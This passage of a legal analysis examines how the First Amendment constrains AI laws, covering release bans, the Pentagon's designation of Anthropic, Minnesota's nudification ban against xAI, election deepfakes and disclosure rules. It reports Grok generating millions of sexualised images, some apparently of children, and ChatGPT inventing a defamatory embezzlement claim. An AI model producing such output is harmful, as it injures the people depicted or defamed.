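*From Gods to Google* (Aviel, Kaminski and colleagues) argues that companies can now describe nearly any rule on digital technology as a restraint on speech, because the technology works through words, images and symbols. Those companies can now cite *Chiles* as well. Governments can reply with the fire example, but only for rules, such as security duties, that would make just as much sense if the model wrote only gibberish.

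*Paxton*, the 2025 case about Texas's age checks for pornographic websites, shows that a law can refer to content and still get intermediate scrutiny. The majority reasoned that a state's power to keep children away from material that is obscene for them includes the ordinary means of enforcement, such as requiring proof of age. It held that adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid proving their age, so the burden on them was incidental. The law survived intermediate scrutiny because protecting children is an important aim and checking identity documents is an established way to pursue it. The three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny because the law applies to websites based on their content and makes it harder for adults to reach protected speech.

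The majority's reasoning could support a rule requiring an age check for a chatbot that produces similar material. It would be much harder to apply to a rule that makes people prove who they are before asking about chemistry, because the majority started from speech that the First Amendment does not protect for children.

### Whether it singles out speakers

Courts distrust laws that favour some speakers over others, because a preference for a speaker may hide a preference for a message. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper, partly because an exemption left only a handful of large newspapers paying it. But the Court upheld a statute that named TikTok. It accepted the different treatment because TikTok had a special characteristic, namely that a foreign adversary could use its control of the company to gather data on a huge number of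 Americans.

Laws on frontier models also apply to a few large companies. A threshold based on computing power should survive a challenge on this ground if the legislature explains why models above the threshold carry more risk. A threshold based on the number of users is harder to defend if the fear is that one person will build a weapon, since a model with few users could help that person just as well.

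Exemptions can also make a rule look content-based. The TikTok law excluded companies with an app used mainly for product, business or travel reviews, and TikTok argued that this made the law content-based. The Court didn't have to decide, because the exclusion didn't affect the provision that named TikTok. An AI bill that exempted models built for news or education would be open to the same argument, and a court might have to rule on it.

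### Whether a developer can obey without changing the answers

Another question is whether a developer can comply without changing the model's answers. This is a practical check, not a legal test, but it catches problems that the other questions miss. Encrypting weights, vetting staff and fixing a server don't change the answers. If a developer can comply only by changing the answers on one subject, a judge will want to know why the government chose that subject.

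The check isn't conclusive. A duty to publish a safety report doesn't change the model, but it compels the developer to speak, which raises separate problems. The rule in *Ward* was content-neutral even though it changed what the audience heard. The Texas law doesn't change any website's material, but which websites it covers depends entirely on that material.

### The hard case: blocking a release because of what a model can explain

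Suppose a bill bars developers from releasing a frontier model if tests show that it gives people without specialist training substantial help in making a biological or chemical weapon. This is a method rule because it governs release and doesn't forbid any particular reply. But testers determine whether the ban applies by asking the model about pathogens and nerve agents and grading its answers.

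A company seeking strict scrutiny would start with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States had listed as a terrorist organisation, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The federal ban on material support for such groups covered training and expert advice. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct, but the Court held that it regulated speech based on its content, because whether the plaintiffs could speak depended on what they said. They would break the law by passing on a specific skill or specialised knowledge, but not by sharing general knowledge.

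The bill draws almost the same line. A model passes the test if it repeats a school textbook but fails if it explains the subject as an expert would. *City of Austin* does little to help the government here, because the testers read the answers to judge their substance. *Chiles* also relied on *Humanitarian Law Project* to reject the idea that a law escapes strict scrutiny because it usually regulates conduct.

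The government would reply that it is testing a product's performance, much like a crash test. The bill aims to prevent deaths, not to suppress ideas. It stops nobody from writing about chemical weapons, and a released model could discuss their history or argue for or against banning them. The government could also cite *Corley*, the DVD case, for the difference between what a program does and what it teaches. It could distinguish *Humanitarian Law Project* because the plaintiffs there wanted to give their own advice, while no AI company is trying to tell people how to make sarin. The government could add that making these weapons is a crime, so help with making them is speech tied to unlawful conduct.

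The company has the stronger argument as long as the dangerous output is text for a person to read. The program in *Corley* unlocked a disc without anyone having to understand it, but weapon instructions do harm only when someone reads and follows them. The exception for speech tied to crime also fits poorly. The Court in *Chiles* looked for a close causal connection to a separate offence, and a general-purpose model is released before any particular user commits any particular crime. *Paxton* would help only if weapon instructions were a category of unprotected speech, and the Court recognizes few such categories. A judge could still rule the other way, since none of these cases involved a test of a machine's abilities, but a drafter should prepare for strict scrutiny.

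Whether a rule counts as content-based or content-neutral could depend on the kind of test that triggers it. If testers have a model attack a practice computer network and record whether it breaks in, the result depends on what the software did, and nobody has to read anything. A rule triggered by that result has a much better chance of counting as neutral than one triggered by marking the model's answers. A laboratory trial that compares untrained people working with and without the model falls somewhere between the two. The examiner counts the steps people complete instead of marking answers, but the result still depends on what the model told them.

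Courts can also uphold a content-based rule. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in *Humanitarian Law Project* because Congress and the executive branch had concluded that even peaceful help frees a terrorist group's resources for violence and lends the group legitimacy. The statute was also narrow, covering only help given to listed foreign groups or under their direction. People remained free to say whatever they liked about those groups independently.

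A release ban could copy those features. It could cover only weapons that could kill large numbers of people, exclude information that anyone can easily find, and rest on written findings by agencies with relevant expertise. It could also let vetted laboratories use a model that the public can't. But the comparison is imperfect, because the statute kept expert advice from a few foreign groups, while a release ban would keep information from the whole public, including people with good reasons to want it.

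### Motive and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Neutral wording does not protect a measure that officials used to punish someone for speaking. Courts have issued two conflicting rulings on this point in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes a supply-chain risk designation, without reference to speech, as a way for the government to exclude a company from defence contracts because of vulnerabilities such as spying or sabotage.

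According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic publicly refused on February 26, 2026. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company. Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk on March 3.

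On August 27, Judge Rita Lin held that this was unlawful retaliation. A retaliation claim doesn't depend on whether a measure is content-based or content-neutral. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government then must prove that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

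The Department's own documents did much to weaken its case. In its memo justifying the designation, the Department said that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The disputed restrictions had been in place for two years, and in that time Anthropic had passed security vetting and received consistent praise. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to invoke a statute for companies essential to national security, and just after it an official told Anthropic that a deal was "very close". The government also conceded that the technology was no riskier than other AI models.

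Lin accepted that the Department could choose another supplier, so quietly ending the contract would have been much easier to defend. She contrasted the case with an executive order that the Ninth Circuit had upheld earlier in 2026. That order had a legitimate national security basis, and hostile remarks appeared only in the talking points that accompanied it. She also quoted *Humanitarian Law Project*, which the government usually prefers to cite when it seeks deference, to show that national security does not excuse judges from doing their job.

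The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on a parallel designation. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that the dispute went before two courts because the Department had relied on two statutes. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in that law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Department's view of the risk.

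The two courts also differ on what caused the designation. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it in an order that attributed the decision to Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract terms, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A retaliation claim fails if that refusal alone, and not the public criticism, was the cause. Lin had considered that explanation and rejected it, partly because the government admitted that it would still have distrusted Anthropic if the company had accepted the terms.

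Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the California decision. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the statute. The court had not answered the request by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch. Both decisions stand for now, but a drafter can't treat either as final.

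Statutes are less exposed to this kind of attack than decisions about one company. In *O'Brien*, some members of Congress had openly wanted to punish protesters, but the Supreme Court refused to strike down an otherwise valid law over a few legislators' statements. *Sorrell* shows that a legislature's formal findings do count. An official who penalises a single company has less protection, since the company can use the official's own posts and memos as evidence. An AI statute can reduce the risk by listing the grounds for a penalty and requiring a hearing first. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process before the penalties took effect.

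### Six sample clauses

1. "A developer must encrypt the weights of every frontier model and record who gains access to them." This is content-neutral, if it burdens speech at all. It makes sense whatever the model says, and complying changes none of the answers.

2. "No one may release a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations until 30 days after safety testing ends." An official applies this by looking at a number, so it is probably content-neutral. It does delay publication, so the drafter should also check it as a prior restraint, and the findings should not complain about what large models say.

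3. "No one may release a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon." A court will probably call this content-based if testers grade written answers. The drafter should gather enough evidence for strict scrutiny before the bill passes.

4. "No one may use an AI agent to enter a computer system without the owner's permission." This regulates conduct. It may catch text that the agent writes on the way in, but only because that text is part of the break-in.

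5. "A chatbot may not give mental-health advice that departs from the prevailing standard of care." This is content-based, and on a disputed subject it may well be viewpoint-based. Colorado defended its law in *Chiles* as a ban on substandard care and lost. A rule that requires proof that the advice injured someone has a better chance, because the Court noted that malpractice suits demand such proof and so leave more room for speech.

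6. "The agency may suspend any developer that it has reason to distrust." The wording is neutral, but it leaves officials free to count a critical interview as a reason for distrust. The drafter should replace "distrust" with a list of specific security failures.

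## Writing rules about what a model may produce

An American legislature can regulate what a model produces in two ways. It can restrict only speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect, or it can restrict protected speech too and try to prove in court that the rule survives strict scrutiny. Recent state laws have struggled with both. Challengers have had laws on AI output struck down in California and put on hold in Minnesota, and Colorado replaced a law on AI discrimination after xAI argued that it regulated speech.

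### The unprotected categories

Legislatures can't create a new unprotected category by deciding that some kind of speech does more harm than good. The federal government proposed roughly that test in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), to defend a ban on selling videos of animal cruelty, and the Supreme Court called it "startling and dangerous". In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, and a majority of the justices agreed that a lie doesn't lose protection just for being a lie. "Dangerous AI output" is therefore not a category, and neither is "AI misinformation". A drafter has to work with the existing ones, each of which has its own conditions:

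- Incitement is speech that someone directs at producing imminent lawless action and that is likely to produce it.
- A true threat is a serious statement that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the government must show that the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take it as a threat.
- Fraud is a falsehood that the speaker knows to be false and uses to mislead someone, usually for money.
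- Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Public figures must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and private people generally have to prove at least carelessness.
- Obscenity is sexual material that appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Most pornography doesn't qualify.
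- Child sexual abuse material is sexual imagery made with real children.
- Speech integral to crime is speech that forms part of an offence, such as hiring a hitman.

Most of these conditions concern somebody's state of mind, which makes them hard to apply when software produces the words. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had given a journalist a made-up claim that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The state judge still ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about such mistakes and Walters couldn't show that it had been careless, let alone that it knew the claim was false.

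The limits of the category for abuse images are also uncertain. A sexual image made by altering an ordinary photograph of a real child falls between a record of real abuse and the wholly virtual images that the Supreme Court protected in 2002. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), a man had put a real girl's face on an adult woman's body. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, held that the picture was not in the unprotected category, because no child had been abused in making it. But the court upheld the prosecution under strict scrutiny. A drafter who wants to cover such images should therefore prepare the evidence that strict scrutiny requires.

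Even within a category of unprotected speech, a legislature can't favor one viewpoint over another. The Supreme Court explained in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) that a government may single out threats against the president for punishment, but may not punish only those that mention the president's policy on inner cities.

### Instructions for making weapons

Expert help with a biological or chemical weapon, the output that worries AI safety researchers most, fits none of these categories neatly. The Supreme Court defined incitement in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about possible "revengeance" against the government. Under that ruling, the state can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker means to bring about lawless action right away and is likely to succeed. A chatbot that explains how to culture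 a pathogen isn't urging anyone to do anything, and the user would need weeks or months to act on the explanation.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) gives governments more legal support for restricting what a model may produce. Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. James Perry, hired by a woman's former husband, followed many of its instructions when he murdered the woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. The families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, held that the First Amendment didn't bar the suit, because *Brandenburg* protects advocating crime but doesn't protect a detailed manual for committing one.

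But to get a quick ruling on the constitutional question, Paladin had agreed that the court could assume it had intended to help criminals and had known that they would use the book. The Fourth Circuit relied on this concession and suggested that a publisher who merely foresaw misuse would be in a different position. Paladin later settled, so no jury decided what it had intended. An AI company is unlikely to make the same concession about its chatbot.

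Congress wrote a similar requirement into section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code in 1999. The section makes it a crime to teach someone how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information on the subject, if the person doing so intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The intent or knowledge requirement protects chemistry lecturers, mining engineers and novelists from prosecution, and is a large part of why the law looks constitutional.

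The same requirement of intent or knowledge makes section 842(p) a poor fit for chatbots. The law does not treat a model as having intent. The developer intends to sell a general-purpose product and normally knows nothing about the user. The user may well intend a massacre, but the section punishes the person who gives the instruction, not the person who receives it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court was similarly reluctant to infer guilty knowledge from a service open to everyone. It held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack just by letting the group use their platforms and failing to remove it.

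The second situation in section 842(p) might sometimes apply. If a user tells a chatbot about a plan to poison a reservoir, and an employee reads the flagged conversation and leaves the account open, the company arguably knows what this recipient intends. A legislature could build on this by requiring companies to cut off a user once staff learn of a violent plan. It could also punish users who seek weapon instructions from an AI system in order to commit a crime. Both rules would probably survive a court challenge and catch some people, but neither would stop a model from helping an attacker who says nothing about the plan.

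Private lawsuits over AI output also generally raise First Amendment questions, the Free Speech Center notes, whether they claim negligence or product liability. A negligence claim requires proof of a duty, a breach and an injury that the breach caused, while a product-liability claim does not require proof of fault. A legislature that wants to ban the instructions themselves, regardless of intent, has to defend the ban under strict scrutiny, and its best precedent is *Humanitarian Law Project*.

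### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota has gone further than any other state in banning a kind of AI output outright. Its law came about because a man used an AI tool to make pornographic pictures and videos of women he knew. Three of them testified to a House committee on February 19, 2026. One, Jessica Guistolise, said that the man, a friend of more than 20 years, had used a family photo from her private Facebook page, and had done the same to over 80 other women. By the summer, the state could also point to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after a new editing feature appeared, including 23,000 that seemed to show children.

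The Minnesota Legislature passed HF 1606 with one vote against it across both chambers, and the governor signed it on May 7. The enacted law, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" images with it or nudifying images on their behalf. To nudify is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person. Intimate parts, as defined in the state's code on sexual crimes, include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. To avoid covering Photoshop, the law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user.

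People shown in the images can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can also seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. If each of 10,000 images counted as one use, the maximum would be $5 billion. A court could impose far less, but a company has to plan for that possibility. A service producing images at the rate in the Grok estimate, about 190 sexualised images a minute worldwide, would pass 10,000 in under an hour, though not all of them would meet the statute's definition or have a link to Minnesota.

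#### What the law leaves out

Minnesota already had a template for a law that could survive strict scrutiny. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on sharing private sexual images without consent, often called a revenge-porn law. Michael Casillas had used a former girlfriend's passwords to find a sexual video of her, and then distributed it. The court accepted that the law restricted some protected speech, but held that it passed strict scrutiny because the harm was grave and the law was narrowly drawn. The supreme courts of Vermont and Indiana have upheld similar laws under the same test.

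Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), by the technology writer Mike Masnick, complains that the legislature ignored nearly every feature that had saved the earlier law.

| | Law upheld in *Casillas* | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Covers only images shared without consent | Applies even if the subject agreed |
| Knowledge | Sharing must be intentional, and the sharer must know or have reason to know that the subject didn't consent | None required |
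| Distribution | Required | Making the image for a user is enough |
| Exemptions | Several, including medical, educational and public-interest uses | Only for tools that need the user's own skill |

Kathryn Tewson, a legal expert whom Masnick quotes, pointed out that she could put xAI in breach by uploading a picture of herself in a sundress and asking for an image of herself in a bikini. xAI gives the example of an image of two heavily built politicians, JB Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers.

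The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered these points in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On consent, it said that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. It borrowed this reasoning from a D.C. Circuit ruling on the DVD-decryption statute, in which the court noted that a teacher who wants to show film clips in class can use a DVD player instead of unlocking the disc. This argument helps the state if a court applies intermediate scrutiny, under which the court considers partly whether people can still communicate in other ways. It helps much less under strict scrutiny, and a camera can't show someone how a surgical result might look.

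The state said that a picture breaks the law only if it is believable, and that parody by definition can't be taken as fact. That reading would protect the sumo wrestler picture, and a court that adopted it would remove one of the law's worst problems. An express exemption for satire would have been safer, since a company deciding whether to block a picture can't be sure a judge will accept the state's reading.

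The state's case is better on distribution. The state argued that the victim is wronged when the tool makes the picture, and that at least one person, the user who asked for it, already has it by then. Laws against sharing take effect only after someone finds the image, and more than half of victims don't know who made theirs. The state's brief compares relying on these laws to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of fixing the leak. xAI had named the state's existing deepfake law and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove such images on request, as less restrictive alternatives. The state replied that xAI's own figures showed the existing laws were working badly.

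Minnesota and xAI disagree about what the law regulates. Minnesota says that it bans a feature of a tool, so the law regulates conduct or is at most content-neutral. The state cites *Corley* and the Third Circuit's decision on gun files, and notes that xAI calls the function a feature it can switch off selectively. xAI says that the law bans pictures because of what they show, and it is probably right. No one can tell whether Grok has broken the law without looking at the picture, and the same feature may lawfully put a hat on the same person. *Chiles* also makes it risky for a state to rely on calling expression something else. But the state's interest is unusually strong, even if strict scrutiny applies, because the harm comes from violating the person in the picture, not from persuading viewers.

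#### The court orders so far

xAI sued on July 27 and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused it on July 31, the day before the law took effect. Frank's *Order* (2026) reasons that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. In August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, the US Justice Department filed in support of xAI.

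On September 4, Frank also refused a preliminary injunction. He repeated the point about delay and found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". He did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* quotes him as calling the issues complex and saying he would give them "full consideration" when ruling on the state's motion to dismiss. The attorney general presented the September ruling as a victory for the law, but it gives almost no indication of whether an output rule of this kind can survive a constitutional challenge.

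The Eighth Circuit then paused the law on October 2 while it considers xAI's appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) relays a CBS Minnesota report that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. Such orders depend partly on the likely outcome of the appeal, so the judges may have seen merit in xAI's case, or they may have disagreed with Frank about the delay. The same court had been strict about delay in February, when it refused to block the state's 2023 law on election deepfakes because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

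#### Liability without fault

The appeal may produce a more important ruling than the one on delay. Kosseff (2026) argues in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal could settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can penalise it. HF 1606 imposes strict liability, so a company breaks the law if its tool makes a forbidden image, however hard the company tried to prevent it. xAI says that it prohibits and blocks such images and bans users who get round its filters, and it has sued some of those users.

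*Smith v. California*, the 1959 bookseller case, is the obvious precedent for xAI, because strict liability can lead a company to hold back lawful material too. Something close to this has already happened in Minnesota, where xAI told the court it would suspend features for users rather than risk the fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

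Minnesota can distinguish xAI from a bookseller, who sells what other people wrote and can't read it all. Grok makes each picture itself, and xAI can have software inspect each one before the user sees it. The state also argued that the company can't "play the proverbial ostrich" about a problem it measures so precisely. By its own count, xAI suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the national centre that tracks child exploitation.

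This is a good argument for holding xAI responsible, but it is an argument that xAI knew. The state could have made the same case under a law requiring proof of knowledge or recklessness, which would be much easier to defend. The state's brief has a similar problem when it relies on *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let film and music companies sue the distributors of file-sharing software. The Court said that suing the distributor may be the only practical option, but it based liability on evidence that the distributors had set out to encourage copyright infringement.

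Minnesota also has a more technical defence, which could end the case without a ruling on fault. It says that xAI has no speech of its own at stake and can't assert its users' speech rights, because xAI bans them from making the images the lawsuit is about. A court might accept that, but xAI can argue that its position is much like that of the bookseller in *Smith*, who was allowed to object to a rule that would have reduced the public's choice of books.

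A redrafted clause would keep most of what Minnesota wanted: "A provider must not generate a realistic intimate image of an identifiable adult if it knows, or consciously disregards a substantial risk, that the person has not consented." A second clause could deal with children, for whom consent is irrelevant. A company would break the first clause if it advertised a tool for undressing classmates, or if it received thousands of complaints and changed nothing, but not if its well-tested filter failed once.

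### Election deepfakes

Rules on political deepfakes are harder to defend in court, because they restrict speech about candidates and *Alvarez* rules out banning lies just because they are false. In 2024 California passed AB 2839, which let people sue over "materially deceptive" election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, sued along with other creators and platforms.

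Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the U.S. District Court ruling on AB 2839, he held that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, and applied strict scrutiny. According to AEI, he accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. The state had cited robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a fake Joe Biden urged Democrats not to vote. The law failed because it went much further than that interest required. It allowed any recipient of the content to sue for damages, so a candidate's supporters could have sued a satirist over a joke.

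A court struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. The Reason Foundation's *Free speech rights secure a legal victory over California's restrictive deepfake laws* explains that the law conflicted with section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what other people post. Whether section 230 also protects a company whose own model generates the content is unsettled, though that company's case is plainly weaker than a social media site's. If an output rule covers both social media sites and AI developers, a court could strike it down for the sites but uphold it for the developers, so the drafter should put the two duties in separate sections.

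States have reason to act, because a convincing fake released the night before an election can mislead voters before anyone corrects it, and a later penalty cannot change the result. The robocalls suggest a narrower way to address this. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court remarked that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That remark would support a ban on knowingly using AI to give voters a false polling date. The Federal Communications Commission was able to fine the consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million without a deepfake law, because the calls had displayed a false caller ID.

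### Colorado's discrimination law and the federal campaign

xAI's other major case tests how far a company can stretch the idea of an output rule. Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. In *xAI v. Weiser*, filed in 2026, xAI argued that complying would mean changing what its model says about fairness and race. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company cited *Moody* and *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. xAI also called terms such as "historical discrimination" too vague, and objected that the law exempted AI used to increase diversity.

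Colorado could answer that it was regulating decisions. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a program drew up the shortlist, and nobody thinks the shortlist is protected the way an essay is. This argument works well for software that scores loan applications but less well for a general chatbot, whose developer might have to adjust its answers on contested questions in case a customer later used it for hiring. The exemption for diversity also gave xAI a plausible claim that the state had taken a side.

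No ruling on the original law settled these arguments. The Justice Department intervened against Colorado, the parties agreed to a pause, and the state replaced the statute. Anyone challenging the replacement would have to build a new case from its text.

The intervention followed a policy President Trump set in a December 2025 executive order. He directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". He criticised Colorado's law by name, on the ground that it might force models to produce false results. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

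An executive order can't cancel a state law. Only an act of Congress or a court ruling can do that. In practice, though, the order means that a state may have to defend its output rule against the federal government's lawyers as well as the company's. The order exempted child-safety laws from the federal legislation it proposed, but the Justice Department still supported xAI against a Minnesota law that the state defends largely as a protection for children.

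### A drafting checklist

1. Name the unprotected category that the rule relies on, and copy its conditions into the text, including the state of mind. If no category fits, plan for strict scrutiny from the first draft.

2. Say whose state of mind counts. "The provider knows" is unclear when a model has the conversation and no employee reads it. The bill could define knowledge as what responsible staff learned from complaints, test results or flagged accounts.

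3. Make lack of consent part of the offence wherever the harm is to a person shown or impersonated.

4. Decide whether the violation is making the output, delivering it to the user or publishing it. If making it is enough, the findings should explain why laws against publication come too late.

5. Exempt news, satire, medicine, education and police work in so many words. Exempt safety testing too, because testers have to try to produce the forbidden output in order to find out whether a filter works.

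6. Protect a provider that took reasonable precautions and fixed failures promptly. List some precautions that qualify, so that a small company can tell whether it complies.

7. Multiply the maximum penalty by a bad day's output. If the answer is in the billions, cap the total or tie it to revenue, since a company facing that figure will block a great deal of lawful material.

8. Leave enforcement to a public official and the people actually harmed. Letting every viewer sue invites political opponents to use the law against each other.

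9. Collect the evidence before the vote. Under strict scrutiny, the state will need to show how often the harm occurs, which existing laws cover it and why they have not worked.

10. Put each kind of output, and each kind of company, in its own section with a severability clause, which tells a court to keep the rest of the law if one part falls. A ban on abuse images shouldn't depend on the fate of a ban on political deepfakes.

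## Writing rules that make developers publish information

A state can require a developer to explain how it built a model without restricting the model's answers. Such a law may ban nothing, but it makes a company disclose something it would rather keep private, and the First Amendment protects silence as well as speech, even when the disclosure is purely factual. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had actually reached charities, even though the figure was true and useful.

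A law that requires developers to publish particular information dictates the content of their speech, so a court normally starts from strict scrutiny. To avoid that test, the state must first show that the disclosure is commercial speech. The court then applies Zauderer review, which is easier for the state to satisfy, if the information is also purely factual and uncontroversial, and Central Hudson if it is not. Until recently, courts applied Zauderer almost automatically to most factual disclosures by businesses, but Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts now disagree about both steps.

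### How the courts have moved the lines

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made *Zauderer* harder to use. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap abortions. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. The Court found that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny, so it didn't decide whether strict scrutiny applied, although companies often cite the case as an example of strict scrutiny.

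A second notice in the same case stated that a centre had no medical licence. This was true and fairly unremarkable, but the requirement failed even under the *Zauderer* standard because California had shown only a hypothetical risk of confusion, and a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. For AI, this part of *NIFLA* may matter more than the part about abortion, because a developer can argue that an AI catastrophe is also hypothetical. But the Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

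A year later, in *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit still upheld a Berkeley rule under Zauderer. The rule made shops warn customers that carrying a connected phone in a pocket could exceed federal guidelines on radiation. The court held that the test covers aims other than preventing deception, and that a statement is factual if it is literally true and not misleading. People disagreed about the danger of phone radiation, but the warning did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. Later panels were stricter and blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

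Two decisions from 2024 matter most to anyone writing an AI transparency law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other categories the state had chosen. The court accepted that a company's existing terms of service might be commercial speech. But it applied strict scrutiny because a company that says whether it treats a post about campus protests as hate speech is giving an opinion. The court worried that a looser rule would make "any compelled disclosure by any business about its activities" commercial speech (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy).

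*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned the California privacy law discussed earlier under facial challenges, which required online services to write reports on the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce them. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement because it made businesses "opine on" the harm that online material might do. California argued that the First Amendment did not apply because the reports were confidential and went to the attorney general on request. The court answered that businesses still had to write them.

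The same court later took a position more favorable to the states. Oregon requires drug makers to explain certain prices to a state agency. The agency publishes what it receives, except for trade secrets, and sometimes publishes those too. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a divided panel held that product-specific economic information of this kind is commercial speech. The panel did not decide whether the Central Hudson or Zauderer test applied, because the law passed Central Hudson, the stricter of the two.

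The Supreme Court may overturn *Stolfi*, which PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade association, has asked it to review. PhRMA objects that the panel upheld the whole law based on a state's interest in correcting "information asymmetries." On June 22, 2026, the Court asked for the federal government's views, which it does for about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it gets each term (Morgan, 2026). xAI (2026), which had its own case on the way to the Ninth Circuit, filed a brief arguing that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle.

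### AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

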